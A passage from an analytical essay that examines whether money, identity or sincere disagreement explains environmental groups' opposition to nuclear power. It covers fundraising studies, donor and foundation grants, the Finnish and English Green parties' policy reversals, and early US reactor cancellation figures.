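Critics often attribute the groups' resistance to nuclear power to money. The closest thing to an admission is a remark that Frances Beinecke, who then led the NRDC, reportedly made at a 2014 lunch with Steve Kirsch, a Californian entrepreneur. According to Kirsch and the climate scientist James Hansen, both supporters of nuclear power cited in Axios' *The left's nuclear problem*, Beinecke said that one reason the group couldn't back nuclear power was that it would lose donations. She did not respond when Axios asked her about it in 2017, and the NRDC declined to comment.

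This account is second-hand, comes from people on one side of the argument, and gives money as only one of several reasons. Axios soon repeated the claim without these qualifications, writing in March 2026 that a former NRDC leader "has said" the group would lose donations. Manish Bapna replied that many people have understandable worries about safety and that NRDC shares them.

### From threat to income

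In a threat appeal, a group asks people to join or give money so that it can fight a danger. People who fear reactors join or donate, and the group hires staff it can pay only if the donations continue. If it later announces that reactors are safer than it had thought, those supporters have a reason to leave. A group can come to depend on fear in this way without anyone lying, if its fundraisers simply send more of the letters that bring in money.

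Competition for donors makes it riskier for a group to change its position. Klar and Piston, in *The influence of competing organisational appeals on individual donations*, found that competing appeals moved money between organizations without raising the total. A group that stopped warning about reactors might therefore lose donors to one that continued.

According to *Soviet-American Dialogue in the Social Sciences*, members' contributions provided most of the money for the large American groups' professional staffs, which included almost 90 full-time lobbyists in Washington by 1985. It is less clear that appeals that warn of a threat bring in more money than other appeals.

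In the best-known experiment on the question, very few people donated. For *Threat as a Motivator of Political Activism*, Miller and Krosnick (2004) worked with the abortion-rights group NARAL Ohio to mail letters to 9,000 women registered as Democrats. One version warned that members of Congress were trying to restrict abortion, another said members were trying to remove restrictions, and a neutral version said neither. Each letter asked for a donation and enclosed a postcard to President Clinton for the woman to sign and return.

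*Loss-Framed Arguments Can Stifle Political Activism* (Levine and Kline, 2019) reports a larger test, run for an environmental group. Levine and Kline emailed about 100,000 women and asked them to sign a petition for clean energy and join the group in doing so. Pacific Standard's *Fear-Based Climate Appeals Can Be Counterproductive* gives the number who signed.

| Response | Threat or loss | Opportunity or gain | Neutral |
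|---|---|---|---|
| Donations to NARAL Ohio | 11 | 10 | 6 |
| Postcards to President Clinton | 23 | 39 | 28 |
| Sign-ups for the environmental group | 269 | 366 | 321 |

The threat letter brought in only five more donations than the neutral letter, a difference that Miller and Krosnick could call marginally significant only by using a looser statistical test than usual. It drew one more donor than the hopeful letter. This experiment therefore adds little to the case that threats increase giving. That case doesn't depend on the 27 women in Ohio, though, because Miller and Krosnick's earlier surveys on gun control and the environment had also linked threats to giving.

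In the petition test, the warning did worse than an appeal that mentioned neither gains nor losses. In a second experiment, Levine and Kline found that warnings discouraged people who had recently had serious illness in the family, apparently by reminding them of their own troubles. An appeal about radiation and cancer could easily have the same effect.

*New evidence suggests that going negative does not motivate political action* (Mann, 2019) describes four more field experiments, on voting and on telephoning a state governor. Negative messages had an advantage in one experiment, but it disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with the same scripts three months later. Yet an environmental group in Washington State got more supporters to act with phrases such as "stop dirty energy" than with "promote clean energy". The results probably depend on the wording, the audience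 and what the group asks people to do. Most of these experiments did not measure donations.

None of these studies tested whether donors leave when a group withdraws a warning, which is the point the critics' argument depends on most. Miller and Krosnick suspected that people grow tired of alarms, and suggested that threats may recruit new members without keeping them active for long. If so, a group could drop an old warning without losing many established supporters, though it might recruit fewer new ones.

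### Membership after the accidents

If threats bring in members, the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl should have helped the groups grow. Dowie's *The Fourth Wave* reports that most of the big national organizations more than doubled their membership in the 1980s and then levelled off.

The Sierra Club grew from 113,000 members in 1970 to 165,000 in 1980 and 650,000 in 1991, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Lecture Notes on Environmental Issues*. Between 1980 and 1991 the Wilderness Society, which works on public land rather than reactors, grew even faster, from 50,000 to 350,000. Historians usually credit much of the growth of the early 1980s to James Watt, President Reagan's first interior secretary, who wanted more drilling and mining on public land. That supports the idea that threats recruit members, but the threat in this case was Watt's plans for public land rather than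 nuclear power. Friends of the Earth in the United States, which had campaigned against reactors for longer than the Sierra Club, was in debt and cutting staff by the mid-1980s.

The yearly accounts of the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, which works only on nuclear issues, cover the Fukushima accident of March 2011. They offer a better test of an accident's effect than counts taken ten years apart, which can't isolate it. InfluenceWatch's *Nuclear Information and Resource Service* lists contributions of $394,144 for the year to January 2011 and $644,045 for the following year, up 63%. Contributions stayed at that level for another year and then fell to $397,102.

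This is what we would expect from the threat explanation, including the drop when public attention moved on. But the increase was about $250,000 a year, and a group this small can gain or lose that much from a few large grants. Its contributions reached $741,635 in the year to January 2017 without any new accident.

### How much of the money was nuclear

Outsiders can't tell what share of the Sierra Club's or Greenpeace's income depends on nuclear campaigns. American nonprofits report income for the whole organization rather than for each campaign, and a member who gives $50 may care about whales, forests and reactors. Staff are just as hard to divide by campaign, since the same lawyer or lobbyist may work on several issues.

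The figures that circulate don't solve this problem. In August 2023 the Capital Research Center, a conservative organization that investigates nonprofits, published *Annual Revenue of Opponents of Carbon-Free Nuclear Power Exceeds $2.3 Billion*, which added up the annual revenue of more than 200 groups with a position against nuclear power. Theaggregation was careful in some ways. It left out state branches, counted only one of each pair of linked organizations, and subtracted $225 million that the six largest groups had given in grants.

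But the Capital Research Center counted each group's whole budget. The largest was the World Wildlife Fund's, at $382 million, and the total also included the $104 million budget of the NAACP, the civil rights organization. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service and Beyond Nuclear, two groups that do spend their money on nuclear issues, had budgets of $623,640 and $520,914. Together they account for about 0.05% of the $2.3 billion.

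The total then grew as the Capital Research Center found more signatures on open letters. Its update, *Combined Annual Revenue of Nuclear Energy Opponents Is $3.3 Billion*, says that one letter added the California Teachers Association, a union with more than $200 million in annual revenue. A teachers' union gets its income from dues, which don't depend on whether it signs a letter about reactors. Another letter added Church World Service, a religious charity with $285 million, and Oxfam America, with $83 million. By the time of *Anti-nuclear advocates raking in $9.3 million per day*, the total had reached $3.4 billion.

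The total can shrink just as abruptly. After the NRDC supported restarting one reactor in Iowa, the Capital Research Center announced in *NRDC adopts nuclear power sanity and exits list of nuclear energy enemies* that it would take the group off its list. That removes $204 million a year from the total because of one preliminary filing.

Other writers then treated the revenue as money spent on the campaign. Bryce wrote in *The Anti-Nuclear Industry Is A $2.3B-Per-Year Racket* that the movement "is spending some $2.3 billion per year". In his Breakthrough Institute essay, Ted Nordhaus cites an estimate, whose source he does not name, that explicitly anti-nuclear groups have budgets of more than $2 billion. He adds that this almost certainly dwarfs the nuclear industry's political spending. The estimate is consistent with the Capital Research Center's first total.

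Nordhaus compares the anti-nuclear side's entire budget with only the nuclear industry's lobbying. The equivalent figure for the industry would be the total revenue of its power stations, which doesn't measure its political strength either. American reactors produce nearly 800 terawatt-hours a year, which would bring in about $32 billion at $40 per megawatt-hour.

In *The odd enemies of nuclear energy* (2025), the Capital Research Center says the charities and civil rights groups on its list oppose nuclear power because they are poorly informed and because left-wing groups tend to adopt one another's causes. It does not cite money as a reason. It notes that only one of the fifteen introductory clauses in the NAACP's 2018 resolution mentions nuclear energy, which looks much more like a favour to allies than a way to raise funds.

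### Oil and gas money

Some critics argue that fossil-fuel companies paid environmental groups to attack a competitor. Their usual first example is Robert O. Anderson, the head of the oil company Atlantic Richfield. The American Nuclear Society's *Robert O. Anderson* quotes a book by the writer F. William Engdahl, who says Anderson helped start Friends of the Earth with $200,000, worth well over $1 million today.

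Engdahl says that Anderson gave the money to target nuclear energy, but in the passage he cites no letter or agreement that shows this. David Brower had opposed the Diablo Canyon reactors for years before he founded Friends of the Earth in 1969. In 1970 the group also joined a lawsuit to stop the trans-Alaska pipeline. Anderson's company, Atlantic Richfield, needed that pipeline to bring its oil to market. Anderson may well have helped the group survive its first years, but he could have been strengthening an opinion he found useful rather than buying it.

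The gas industry's gifts to the Sierra Club are better documented and much larger. *Time* magazine revealed in 2012 that the club had accepted more than $25 million between 2007 and 2010, mostly from Aubrey McClendon, the chief executive of Chesapeake Energy. The money paid for the club's campaign against coal, which competes with gas. In *Not so strange bedfellows*, Adams urges journalists to look for similar links between anti-nuclear groups and businesses that would gain from less competition. He is a pro-nuclear advocate, but the request is reasonable, since gas also competes with reactors.

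The club adopted its position on nuclear power in 1974, before it received these gifts, so they can't be the source of that position. It also kept the position after its new director, Michael Brune, stopped taking the money in 2010. The gifts may have softened the club's position on gas for a time. Its leaders presented gas as a cleaner substitute for coal while the money was coming in, and the club campaigned much harder against gas afterwards. But the club was also willing to lose a great deal of money over a policy, since Brune reportedly turned down another $30 million.

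A third accusation is that Russian gas interests paid American groups through the Sea Change Foundation, a large funder of climate work. The NRDC denies this on its page *Reality Check*, which says that all of Sea Change's money comes from one American family, the Simonses, and that a front group invented the Russian connection. The NRDC is not a neutral source, but no payment from a Russian company to the foundation has come to light.

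### Foundation grants

Foundations gave large sums to the same groups, and these grants are better documented. Nisbet (2018), in *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years*, sorted 2,502 American climate and energy grants, totaling $556.7 million, that 19 foundations made between 2011 and 2015. The Park Foundation gave $175,000 for work opposing nuclear plants on grounds of cost and safety. None of the foundations gave anything to promote nuclear power or make it cheaper.

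So about three cents of every hundred dollars went to opposing nuclear power. The Sierra Club received the most, $48.9 million, but $35 million of that came from the Bloomberg and MacArthur foundations for its work against coal. Nisbet classified each grant by its main purpose, so his figures would leave out a general grant that a group spent partly on opposing reactors. They also exclude gifts from members.

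Bryce interprets these figures differently. In *Environmentalists Foolishly Go to War Against Nuclear Power*, he says that environmental groups rarely mention the climate benefits of nuclear power because "there's no money in it". Grants for supporting nuclear power were indeed scarce, but foundations gave almost nothing for opposing it either. That is hard to reconcile with his other article, which describes a $2.3 billion "racket".

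Foundations could still have discouraged groups from reconsidering their opposition to nuclear power. They spent $140.3 million on policies for renewable energy and efficiency, so a group that wanted to study reactors would have had to look elsewhere for support. Nisbet also reports an old complaint that the Energy Foundation, which several large donors set up in 1991 to distribute their grants, warned groups they might lose funding if they questioned its aims. Other researchers found that the donors supported a wider range of groups and strategies than the critics admitted. In any case, the Sierra Club had opposed new reactors for 17 years before the Energy Foundation existed.

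More recent donor lists have the same weakness as the revenue totals. The Capital Research Center's *The opposition to emissions-free nuclear power* counts at least $80 million from Bloomberg Philanthropies between 2020 and 2023 to groups that have opposed nuclear power, but it doesn't show that the money paid for their opposition. The head of Bloomberg's environment programme told Axios in 2017 that Bloomberg "doesn't oppose nuclear" and that coal killed more people. Inside Philanthropy's *Philanthropy's Critical Nuclear Moment* (2019) reports that some large climate funders support organizations on both sides of the nuclear debate.

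By 2023 some anti-nuclear work had become harder to fund. The NRDC closed its nuclear programme that year and laid off its senior nuclear lawyer, Geoffrey Fettus, who had spent decades suing the government over radioactive waste. A *New York Times* story in the Las Vegas Sun (2023) attributes this to donors moving from toxic and radioactive pollution to climate change. Marylia Kelley, a campaigner in California, said that foundations with nuclear programmes "have left those fields entirely".

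### Predictions and the record

The groups that work only on opposing nuclear power, including Beyond Nuclear, stayed opposed the longest. This would be expected if fear of losing income kept groups from changing their position, but it would be just as likely if money had played no part, because people who care enough to start a group against nuclear power are also the least likely to change their minds.

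If fundraising explains opposition to nuclear power, large groups with many causes should have softened their positions first, because they had other ways to raise funds. Their record supports the critics much less. The Sierra Club can raise money for its well-funded coal campaign, and Greenpeace for its work on the oceans, yet both remained opposed even to working reactors. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which owed far more of its reputation to work on reactor safety than they did, had accepted by 2004 that the country could not close its plants quickly. The prediction could still hold if the Sierra Club's donors feel more strongly about reactors than those of the Union of Concerned Scientists, but showing that would require evidence about the donors.

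The NRDC fits the fundraising explanation better. It supported the Iowa restart only after closing its nuclear programme, when it had less nuclear work left to protect. But it helped negotiate the Illinois deal in 2016, while the programme was still running.

If fundraising explained the groups' positions, those positions should also have followed donors' opinions. The Sierra Club's did in 1979, when most members backed its policy against new reactors. Since then the match has been poor, at least if donors think like the general public. Gallup found record American support for nuclear power in 2010, at 62%, but the large groups did not change their positions. Support had fallen to 44% by the spring of 2016. That June, the *Wall Street Journal* report that the Sierra Club disputed (Harder 2016) described several of the groups as softening because of climate change. The timing of the NRDC's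 filing in Iowa fits better, since it came after support had recovered to 61%.

Donors to environmental groups differ from Americans as a whole, and many are Democrats. In a Pew survey cited by the Capital Research Center, 49% of Democrats wanted more nuclear power, while about 90% wanted more wind and solar. With Democrats so evenly divided on nuclear power, a group that changed sides might lose some donors and attract others. Its managers could reasonably worry more about the losses, because they hear complaints from current donors and don't know who the new ones would be.

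The critics have shown that groups which work only on nuclear issues depend on money given for that work, and that one of them received much more of it after Fukushima. They have not shown that the Sierra Club or Greenpeace kept its position to protect its income, and the dates are evidence against the claim that fossil-fuel companies bought the opposition. The groups' fundraising records could provide more evidence, particularly the results of test mailings with and without a warning about reactors, and the number of members who leave after a change of policy. The NRDC's decision in Iowa gives it a chance to count how many members leave.

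## Identity, members and staff as an explanation

Stephen Tindale, who ran Greenpeace's British branch in the early 2000s, told the *Independent* in 2009 that changing his mind about nuclear power had been "kind of like a religious conversion". He said that opposing it had for a long time been an essential part of being an environmentalist. If many people in the groups felt as he did, they could have kept their position for decades without considering donations.

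Several theories explain why organizations and their members hold on to a view. Critics of the anti-nuclear groups tend to treat these theories as one, although the theories predict different behaviour.

### Theories of organizations and beliefs

Robert Michels, a German sociologist and former member of the Social Democratic Party, asked in *Political Parties* (1911) why the party had become so bureaucratic and cautious when it was committed to democracy and revolution. He argued that a large organization needs full-time officials, who come to control its money, newspapers and information. Many of the party's officials had been manual workers and did not want to go back to the factory. They began to treat the party's survival as the goal and avoided anything that might endanger it.

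Michels therefore predicts that officials with salaries to protect will be cautious, avoiding both sudden changes of policy and extreme positions that drive people away. The Sierra Club fits only half of this prediction. Its staff set out the 2017 procedure for making exceptions to its nuclear policy, while volunteers promoted the 2023 resolution that called for tougher opposition.

David Sills studied a different problem in *The Volunteers* (1957), which is about the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the American charity behind the March of Dimes. The foundation had paid for much of the research on polio, and in 1955 a trial showed that Jonas Salk's vaccine worked. The foundation still had thousands of local chapters, but polio was declining. Sills thought it could find new work, partly because many volunteers already saw it as more than a polio charity. In 1958 it took up birth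 defects. Sociologists call this goal succession, in which an organization adopts a new goal after it achieves the first one or the first one becomes irrelevant.

Goal succession predicts that a group in the polio foundation's position will drop its finished cause and give its staff and volunteers another. People often cite the foundation as a warning about groups that outlive their purpose, but this prediction is the opposite of what critics say happened with nuclear power. Many anti-nuclear activists did change causes in the early 1980s, when American utilities had stopped ordering reactors, and joined the campaign for a freeze on nuclear weapons. But goal succession can't explain why the Sierra Club, which had plenty of other causes, readopted its nuclear policy in 2024.

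The Woman's Christian Temperance Union is a better precedent for a group that won't give up its cause. It had helped bring about Prohibition, and the sociologist Joseph Gusfield found in 1955 that it still demanded total abstinence two decades after repeal. Drinking had become respectable among the kind of prosperous women who once led the union, and fewer of them joined. The members who remained resented the change.

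In *Social Movement Organizations* (1966), Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash argued that Michels had described only one possible outcome, since a group can also split, merge, fade away or become more radical. They thought the outcome depended largely on how much a group asks of its members. A group that asks for little more than a subscription is soon affected by a change in public opinion, because members can easily leave. A group that expects members to share a doctrine and give up much of their time is better insulated from outside opinion, but more likely to split. By this reasoning, small committees of devoted campaigners should keep their goal longest, while a mass-membership group such as the Sierra Club should follow public opinion. The first prediction fits the nuclear record better than the second.

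Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, explains attitudes to risk without reference to organizations. In his theory of cultural cognition, people judge facts about risk in ways that fit the values of those around them. They have much more to lose from disagreeing with friends than from being wrong about reactors, which hardly affects them individually. Kahan and his colleagues place people on two scales. One runs from hierarchical people, who are comfortable with differences of rank, to egalitarian people, who distrust such differences. The other runs from individualists, who want people to look after themselves, to communitarians, who want society to provide. Egalitarian communitarians tend to be suspicious of industry and usually rate nuclear power as more dangerous than hierarchical individualists do.

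In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman tested the theory on 1,500 American adults. They invented a scientist with degrees from leading universities, a professorship and membership of the National Academy of Sciences, and wrote two versions of an extract from his book on nuclear waste. He called deep burial safe in one and dangerous in the other. Each participant saw one version and said whether he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. Hierarchical individualists were more inclined to accept him as an expert if he called burial safe, and egalitarian communitarians if he called it dangerous. The effect was weaker for nuclear waste than for the study's other two subjects, climate change and concealed handguns.

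This could explain how both sides come to believe that most experts agree with them. It doesn't prove bias, because someone who already has good reasons to think waste is dangerous may sensibly doubt a stranger who denies it. A 2012 survey by Kahan and other colleagues is harder to explain this way. It found that the gap between the two groups' views on nuclear power was wider among people who knew more science and were better with numbers. If ignorance had caused the disagreement, the gap should have been narrower among these people.

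### How identity can protect a policy

Kahan's theory concerns individuals and does not explain how their loyalties become an organization's settled policy. One way is through the stories a group tells about its origins. Greenpeace began with a voyage against a nuclear test, and opposition to nuclear weapons was a founding principle of the Green Party of England and Wales. Members find it hard to treat a policy with that history as a technical question. When the party dropped its opposition to reactors in 2026, campaigners in Cumbria, the county that contains Sellafield, wrote that it had abandoned its "reason for being" (nuclear-news, *2026 George Monbiot Nuclear Greenwash Award goes to the UK Green Party*, 2026). The European Conservative's *Go Green, Go Nuclear* quotes Greenpeace spokesman Francisco del Pozo as saying, "You can't be a pacifist and pro-nuclear. And certainly not an environmentalist."

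Hiring is a less visible influence on a group's policy. People who think reactors are dangerous are more likely to apply for a job campaigning against them, and the staff who interview them have little reason to prefer a sceptic. The staff therefore don't question the policy or have to defend it to each other.

Dissenters often find it easier to leave a group than to win the argument within it. After the Sierra Club's dispute over the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in the 1960s, opponents of the plant left to found Friends of the Earth, so the new group began with almost no one who would have defended reactors.

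Admitting a mistake also becomes more painful as its consequences grow. A campaigner who accepts the estimates of deaths from Germany's first closures must accept that the campaign's success contributed to them. Groups that change their position tend to avoid admitting a mistake. The Union of Concerned Scientists denied in 2018, with some justification, that it had changed its position. The English Greens' energy spokesperson called her party's reversal an "evolution".

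### People who changed sides

Five well-known environmentalists came out in favour of nuclear power between 2005 and 2011.

| Person | Earlier role | Went public | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stewart Brand | Founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog* | 2005 | Climate change |
| Patrick Moore | Early leader of Greenpeace, left in 1986 | 2005–2006 | Emissions and reliable power |
| Mark Lynas | Environmental writer and activist | 2008 | Climate change |
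| Stephen Tindale | Director of Greenpeace UK until 2005 | 2009 | Climate change |
| George Monbiot | Columnist for the *Guardian* | 2011 | The limited harm from Fukushima |

None of them worked for an anti-nuclear group when he announced his change of mind. Tindale said that his views had shifted gradually over the four years since he left Greenpeace, and that reports of melting permafrost in Siberia had made him see how urgent climate change was. He might have reached the same conclusion while he was still director, but he would have had to persuade the whole organization or resign.

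In *Why we should support nuclear power*, Tindale (2014) says that he campaigned against it for 20 years, "then decided I'd been wrong, and said so". His main argument was that Britain was aiming to get 15% of its energy from renewables by 2020, and even if it doubled that share in the next five years, it would have to get the other 70% from something else. He still disagreed with the industry about reprocessing used fuel, which he thought was a waste of money and a needless source of pollution. If he had merely swapped one group's views for another's, we'd expect him to have dropped that objection too.

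Of the five, only Monbiot seems to have changed his mind mainly because of evidence about accidents. He had been neutral on nuclear power until March 2011, when he observed that an enormous earthquake and tsunami had hit an old plant with poor safety features and that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had yet received a lethal dose of radiation. He then asked Helen Caldicott, a leading anti-nuclear campaigner, for her sources and decided that they did not support her claims. Fifteen years later, the Cumbrian campaigners still award a mock prize for "nuclear greenwash" in his name.

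Lynas said in 2009 that he had equivocated for years because he feared rejection, and compared the experience to telling one's parents that one is gay. Brand gave a more mundane explanation in *Whole Earth Discipline* (2009), writing that he could have looked into nuclear power many years earlier but had been too lazy. Many people probably hold their opinions on reactors for the same reason, which has little to do with money or identity.

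Moore's case is the least informative. In 1976 he ranked nuclear plants second only to nuclear warheads among the most dangerous devices ever made. By 2006 he was co-chairing a coalition that promoted reactors with money from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's lobby group. The funding doesn't show he was insincere, but it would be odd to suspect anti-nuclear groups because of their income and ignore his.

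Five famous converts are a poor sample, because people who reconsider and stay opposed rarely write articles about it. Some less prominent people also changed their minds without leaving their organisations. Mark Dawes, a Green Party activist in London for more than 20 years, looked at nuclear power again because of climate change and "realised I was wrong", according to Greens For Nuclear Energy's *What people say*. The campaign chose its own testimonials, but Dawes and others like him stayed in a party where members could vote on the policy.

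### The Finnish Greens in 2022

Finland's Green Party left the government in 2002 to protest parliament's approval of a new reactor, as DW reported, and left another coalition in 2014 over a later reactor project. But by 2022 it wanted to make small reactors easier to build.

In 2008, members of Finland's Green Party who wanted policy to follow scientific evidence founded an internal working group called Viite. They argued for "technology-neutral" climate policy, meaning that the party should focus on cutting emissions, whichever energy source achieved it. Törmänen (2022), in *How Finland's Green Party Chose Nuclear Power*, recalls that this provoked hostility, as many of the party's activists had started out in anti-nuclear protests. Opponents told Viite's members that they were in the wrong party, and some accused them of taking the nuclear industry's money. The members stayed polite and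 turned up wherever people were discussing the issue. They also had senior allies, including Osmo Soininvaara, a former party chair who had helped to found the group.

The party changed its policy in steps. In 2014 it stopped seeking the early closure of existing plants. Four of its candidates publicly supported nuclear power around the 2017 local elections, in which the party won more than 12% of the vote, its best result up to then (Forbes' *Finland's Green Party And Nuclear Power* (2017)). Four candidates can't explain a national result, but their views evidently did not do the party great harm.

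About 400 delegates met in Joensuu in May 2022 to adopt a programme for the 2023–2027 parliamentary term. MTV Uutiset reported that the programme would be the basis for the election campaign and any coalition talks. Opponents of nuclear power proposed amendments, and delegates voted by holding up coloured signs. Törmänen, a voting delegate, said these amendments had very little support. *Finland's Green Party endorses nuclear power* (Lynas, 2022) describes the vote for the new position as overwhelming. Both Törmänen and Lynas supported that position, and neither gives a count.

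The programme calls nuclear power "sustainable energy" and asks for simpler approval of small modular reactors. It also supports replacing a cancelled Russian-supplied plant with the same amount of steady low-carbon power. According to the translation in Nucleation Capital's *Green Party of Finland backs nuclear*, the programme supports longer licences for existing reactors if Finland's radiation and nuclear safety authority considers them safe. This condition specifies who decides whether it has been met, which the Sierra Club's 1974 conditions did not.

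### The Green Party of England and Wales in 2026

At the Green Party of England and Wales's conference in Brighton in October 2026, members voted to delete the party's policy that "nuclear power, coal and incineration of waste will be phased out" (Jarvis 2026, *Green Party abandons opposition to nuclear power*).

World Nuclear News' *Green Party drops nuclear phase-out policy* (2026) reproduces the wording of motion C03. The motion commits the party to phasing out generators that are incompatible with low-carbon goals, "such as fossil fuels". Most electricity is to come from offshore wind, onshore wind and rooftop solar. The motion lists nuclear fission among other low-carbon sources, alongside hydroelectric, tidal and geothermal. It also removes the party's demand for an immediate ban on shipping nuclear fuel, plutonium and high-level waste.

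The party did not endorse new reactors, but its elected representatives may now support or oppose each one on its merits. Carla Denyer, the MP who speaks for the party on energy, said she would keep existing plants running, because much of their carbon footprint comes from building them, and would consider new ones "very carefully". In 2023 she had said that nuclear power was not going to help in the climate emergency. Her new position passes the test of evenness that Greenpeace failed in Germany, because she applies her objections about cost and speed only to unbuilt plants.

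Ordinary members pushed the Green Party to drop its opposition to nuclear power. Many of the party's leaders had criticised nuclear power, and Zack Polanski, the leader, had compared investing in new reactors to "creating a fax machine", according to nuclear-news' *Green party drops longstanding opposition to nuclear power* (2026), which reprints a *Guardian* report. The motion came from Greens for Nuclear, a campaign within the party. Eugene McCarthy, one of the campaign's founders, conceded that renewables were cheaper and quicker to build, but he wanted reactors as well because he thought they could supply steady power and the climate crisis was too urgent to rule anything out.

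Members who attend the conference make policy by majority vote, though the party does not have to include that policy in its election manifesto. Jarvis (2026) points out in *Anti-Zionist and pro-nuclear* that they had rejected similar proposals before, often by huge margins. But the party grew from fewer than 70,000 members when Polanski became leader in September 2025 to more than 200,000 a year later, so roughly two thirds had joined in between. Nobody has shown how the new members voted on C03, but they probably explain more of the sudden reversal than any new evidence does.

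The losing side kept campaigning. Besides the open letter from campaigners at Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, members in Wales drafted an emergency motion for the annual meeting of the Welsh party, a separate body within the larger one, in November. Shipton (2026), in *'Keep Wales nuclear free' pleads activist in wake of Green Party policy change*, reported that a leading activist would urge the Welsh party to keep opposing nuclear projects. The drafters argued that all of Wales could count as one "case" under the new case-by-case policy, and that the criteria ruled out reactors there because no Green government had put them into effect. Greens For Nuclear replies in *Emergency Blogpost For Welsh Emergency Motion* (2026) that, by this reasoning, the Welsh party would have to oppose every kind of power station until it was in government.

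### Youth, votes and elections

Young people pushed for the change in both parties. The Finnish branch of Fridays for Future, the school strike movement, publicly disagreed with Greta Thunberg about nuclear power in December 2021. Peppi Seppälä, who led the Young Greens of Finland for two years, told the industry forum Foro Nuclear that people were wrong to think nuclear power was dangerous. In England and Wales, the Young Greens voted to support it about three years before the main party changed its position. A 24-year-old wrote the Welsh blog post and claims to be one of the oldest members of Greens for Nuclear.

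Young members did not march after Chernobyl or spend years campaigning against a plant, so they can change the policy without admitting they were wrong. But youth alone isn't enough to change a group's policy. Ia Aanstoot, an 18-year-old Swedish activist, asked Greenpeace in 2023 to drop its "old-fashioned and unscientific opposition" (ANS's *Climate activist launches "Dear Greenpeace" campaign to support nuclear energy* (2023)). Greenpeace's supporters do not vote on its policy, and it ignored her request.

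Binding votes gave the young members in the two parties a way to win. But such votes don't guarantee a change. Sierra Club members elect the board and can force a referendum, as they did in 1967, yet the club hasn't changed its position. Votes may matter mainly when many new people have joined, or when an organized faction keeps bringing the issue to a vote.

Elections are a less convincing explanation in England, where the party had been contesting them for decades while its conference kept voting down the idea. They probably mattered more in Finland. Public opposition to nuclear power fell there from 42% in 2011 to 18% in 2021, and the Greens' position had already lost them places in government. Finnish parties also get much of their money from the state in proportion to their seats, so they depend more on voters than on donors. After changing their position, the Greens fell from 20 seats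 to 13 in the 2023 election, although commentators mostly blamed tactical voting for other parties.

Other Green parties faced elections and still opposed nuclear power. The Scottish Greens responded to the British government's plans for new reactors by calling nuclear power "unsafe, inefficient and unreliable" in *Nuclear power expansion will leave toxic legacy for future generations*. Germany's Greens helped close the country's last reactors in 2023, when most Germans thought this was a mistake but most Green supporters approved. A party that needs votes listens first to its likely voters, who can be as attached to the old position as any group's donors.

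### Identity, money and sincere disagreement

The simplest rival explanation is that members have looked at the evidence and judge the risks differently. This is hard to separate from identity. For example, in *Disastrous motion at Green Party Conference*, the British energy researcher David Toke accuses the English Greens of having "cut off" their roots, which sounds like a complaint about betrayal. But he also argues that civil nuclear programmes help countries in the Middle East acquire weapons, and that new plants are slow to build and expensive. Andrew Stirling, a professor who has advised the government on energy, called the motion "completely irrational" because renewables with storage would cut emissions faster for the same money. The Green Party's *Nuclear power is a distraction from cleaner, cheaper solutions, say Greens* (2022) had made the same case, and added that rising seas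 and extreme weather threaten plants that need cooling water.

These are serious reasons for opposing new reactors, and we don't need a theory of identity to explain why people accept them. But they don't explain why a group would want to close a working reactor while coal plants were still running. A person who worries above all about nuclear weapons or a rare catastrophe could consistently want that, as David Brower did. But the Sierra Club and Greenpeace also claimed to prioritize climate change and clean air, and their position is much harder to derive from those aims. Loyalty to an old cause explains it better than the evidence on risk does.

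People can sincerely hold a position that their identity has shaped. The people in Kahan's experiment presumably meant what they said about the scientist. A group that attracts, hires and keeps people with the same fears will be full of sincere opponents, and its position may outlast the reasons for it without anyone arguing in bad faith. If that happened, the position should change when different people join, even if few of the original members change their minds. The English vote looks very much like this. Finland is a mixed case, since Viite spent 14 years persuading its colleagues, but newcomers helped there too. Törmänen joined only in 2019, after leading a small liberal party and Finland's ecomodernist society, which supports nuclear power.

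Money explains less of this evidence. Lynas feared rejection, and Tindale no longer worked for Greenpeace when he reconsidered. Supporters may also have been less opposed to nuclear power than the groups assumed. In a 2020 Survation poll, 46% of people classed as "Greens" wanted to replace Britain's nuclear stations when they wore out, according to Greens For Nuclear Energy's *Almost half (46%) of 'Greens' support replacing the UK's nuclear power stations* (2020). Greens For Nuclear Energy (2022) reported that in an Ipsos poll two years later, most people involved in environmental campaigning organizations broadly supported nuclear power. A pro-nuclear campaign commissioned both polls, and its choice of questions may have raised the level of support they found. If the polls are even roughly right, the groups had less to fear from their donors than Frances Beinecke's reported remark suggests.

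The fourth premise, that money and identity kept the groups from changing, is therefore about half right. Identity probably helped to keep Greenpeace and the Sierra Club opposed to working reactors, and it would plausibly do the same in a group with no other cause. The evidence is circumstantial, because nobody has published a study of how these groups hired staff, treated dissenters or debated the question internally. The case for money remains weak. The groups had a stake in the issue mainly because their standing and purpose depended on it. Members with different histories could change the policy where the rules let them vote on it.

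## Whether the opposition caused the stagnation

American utilities ordered 42 reactors in 1973 and four in 1975. This collapse complicates the claim that anti-nuclear groups caused the stagnation, because it came while most Americans still wanted more plants. Just before Three Mile Island, supporters of building more still outnumbered opponents by 53% to 29% in a poll cited in Wilson Quarterly's *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985*. Opponents became the majority only after the accident.

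### Orders and cancellations before Three Mile Island

The yearly figures from EIA show how early the boom ended.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 21 | 0 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 |

Utilities had cancelled 53 reactors by the end of 1978, 43% of the 124 cancelled by 2003. Hultman and Koomey (2013) put the share at 40% for all cancellations between 1960 and 2010. In *Who Killed Nuclear Energy and How to Revive It*, Penney (2022) reports 80 cancellations between 1974 and 1978, but the EIA lists only 46 for those years.

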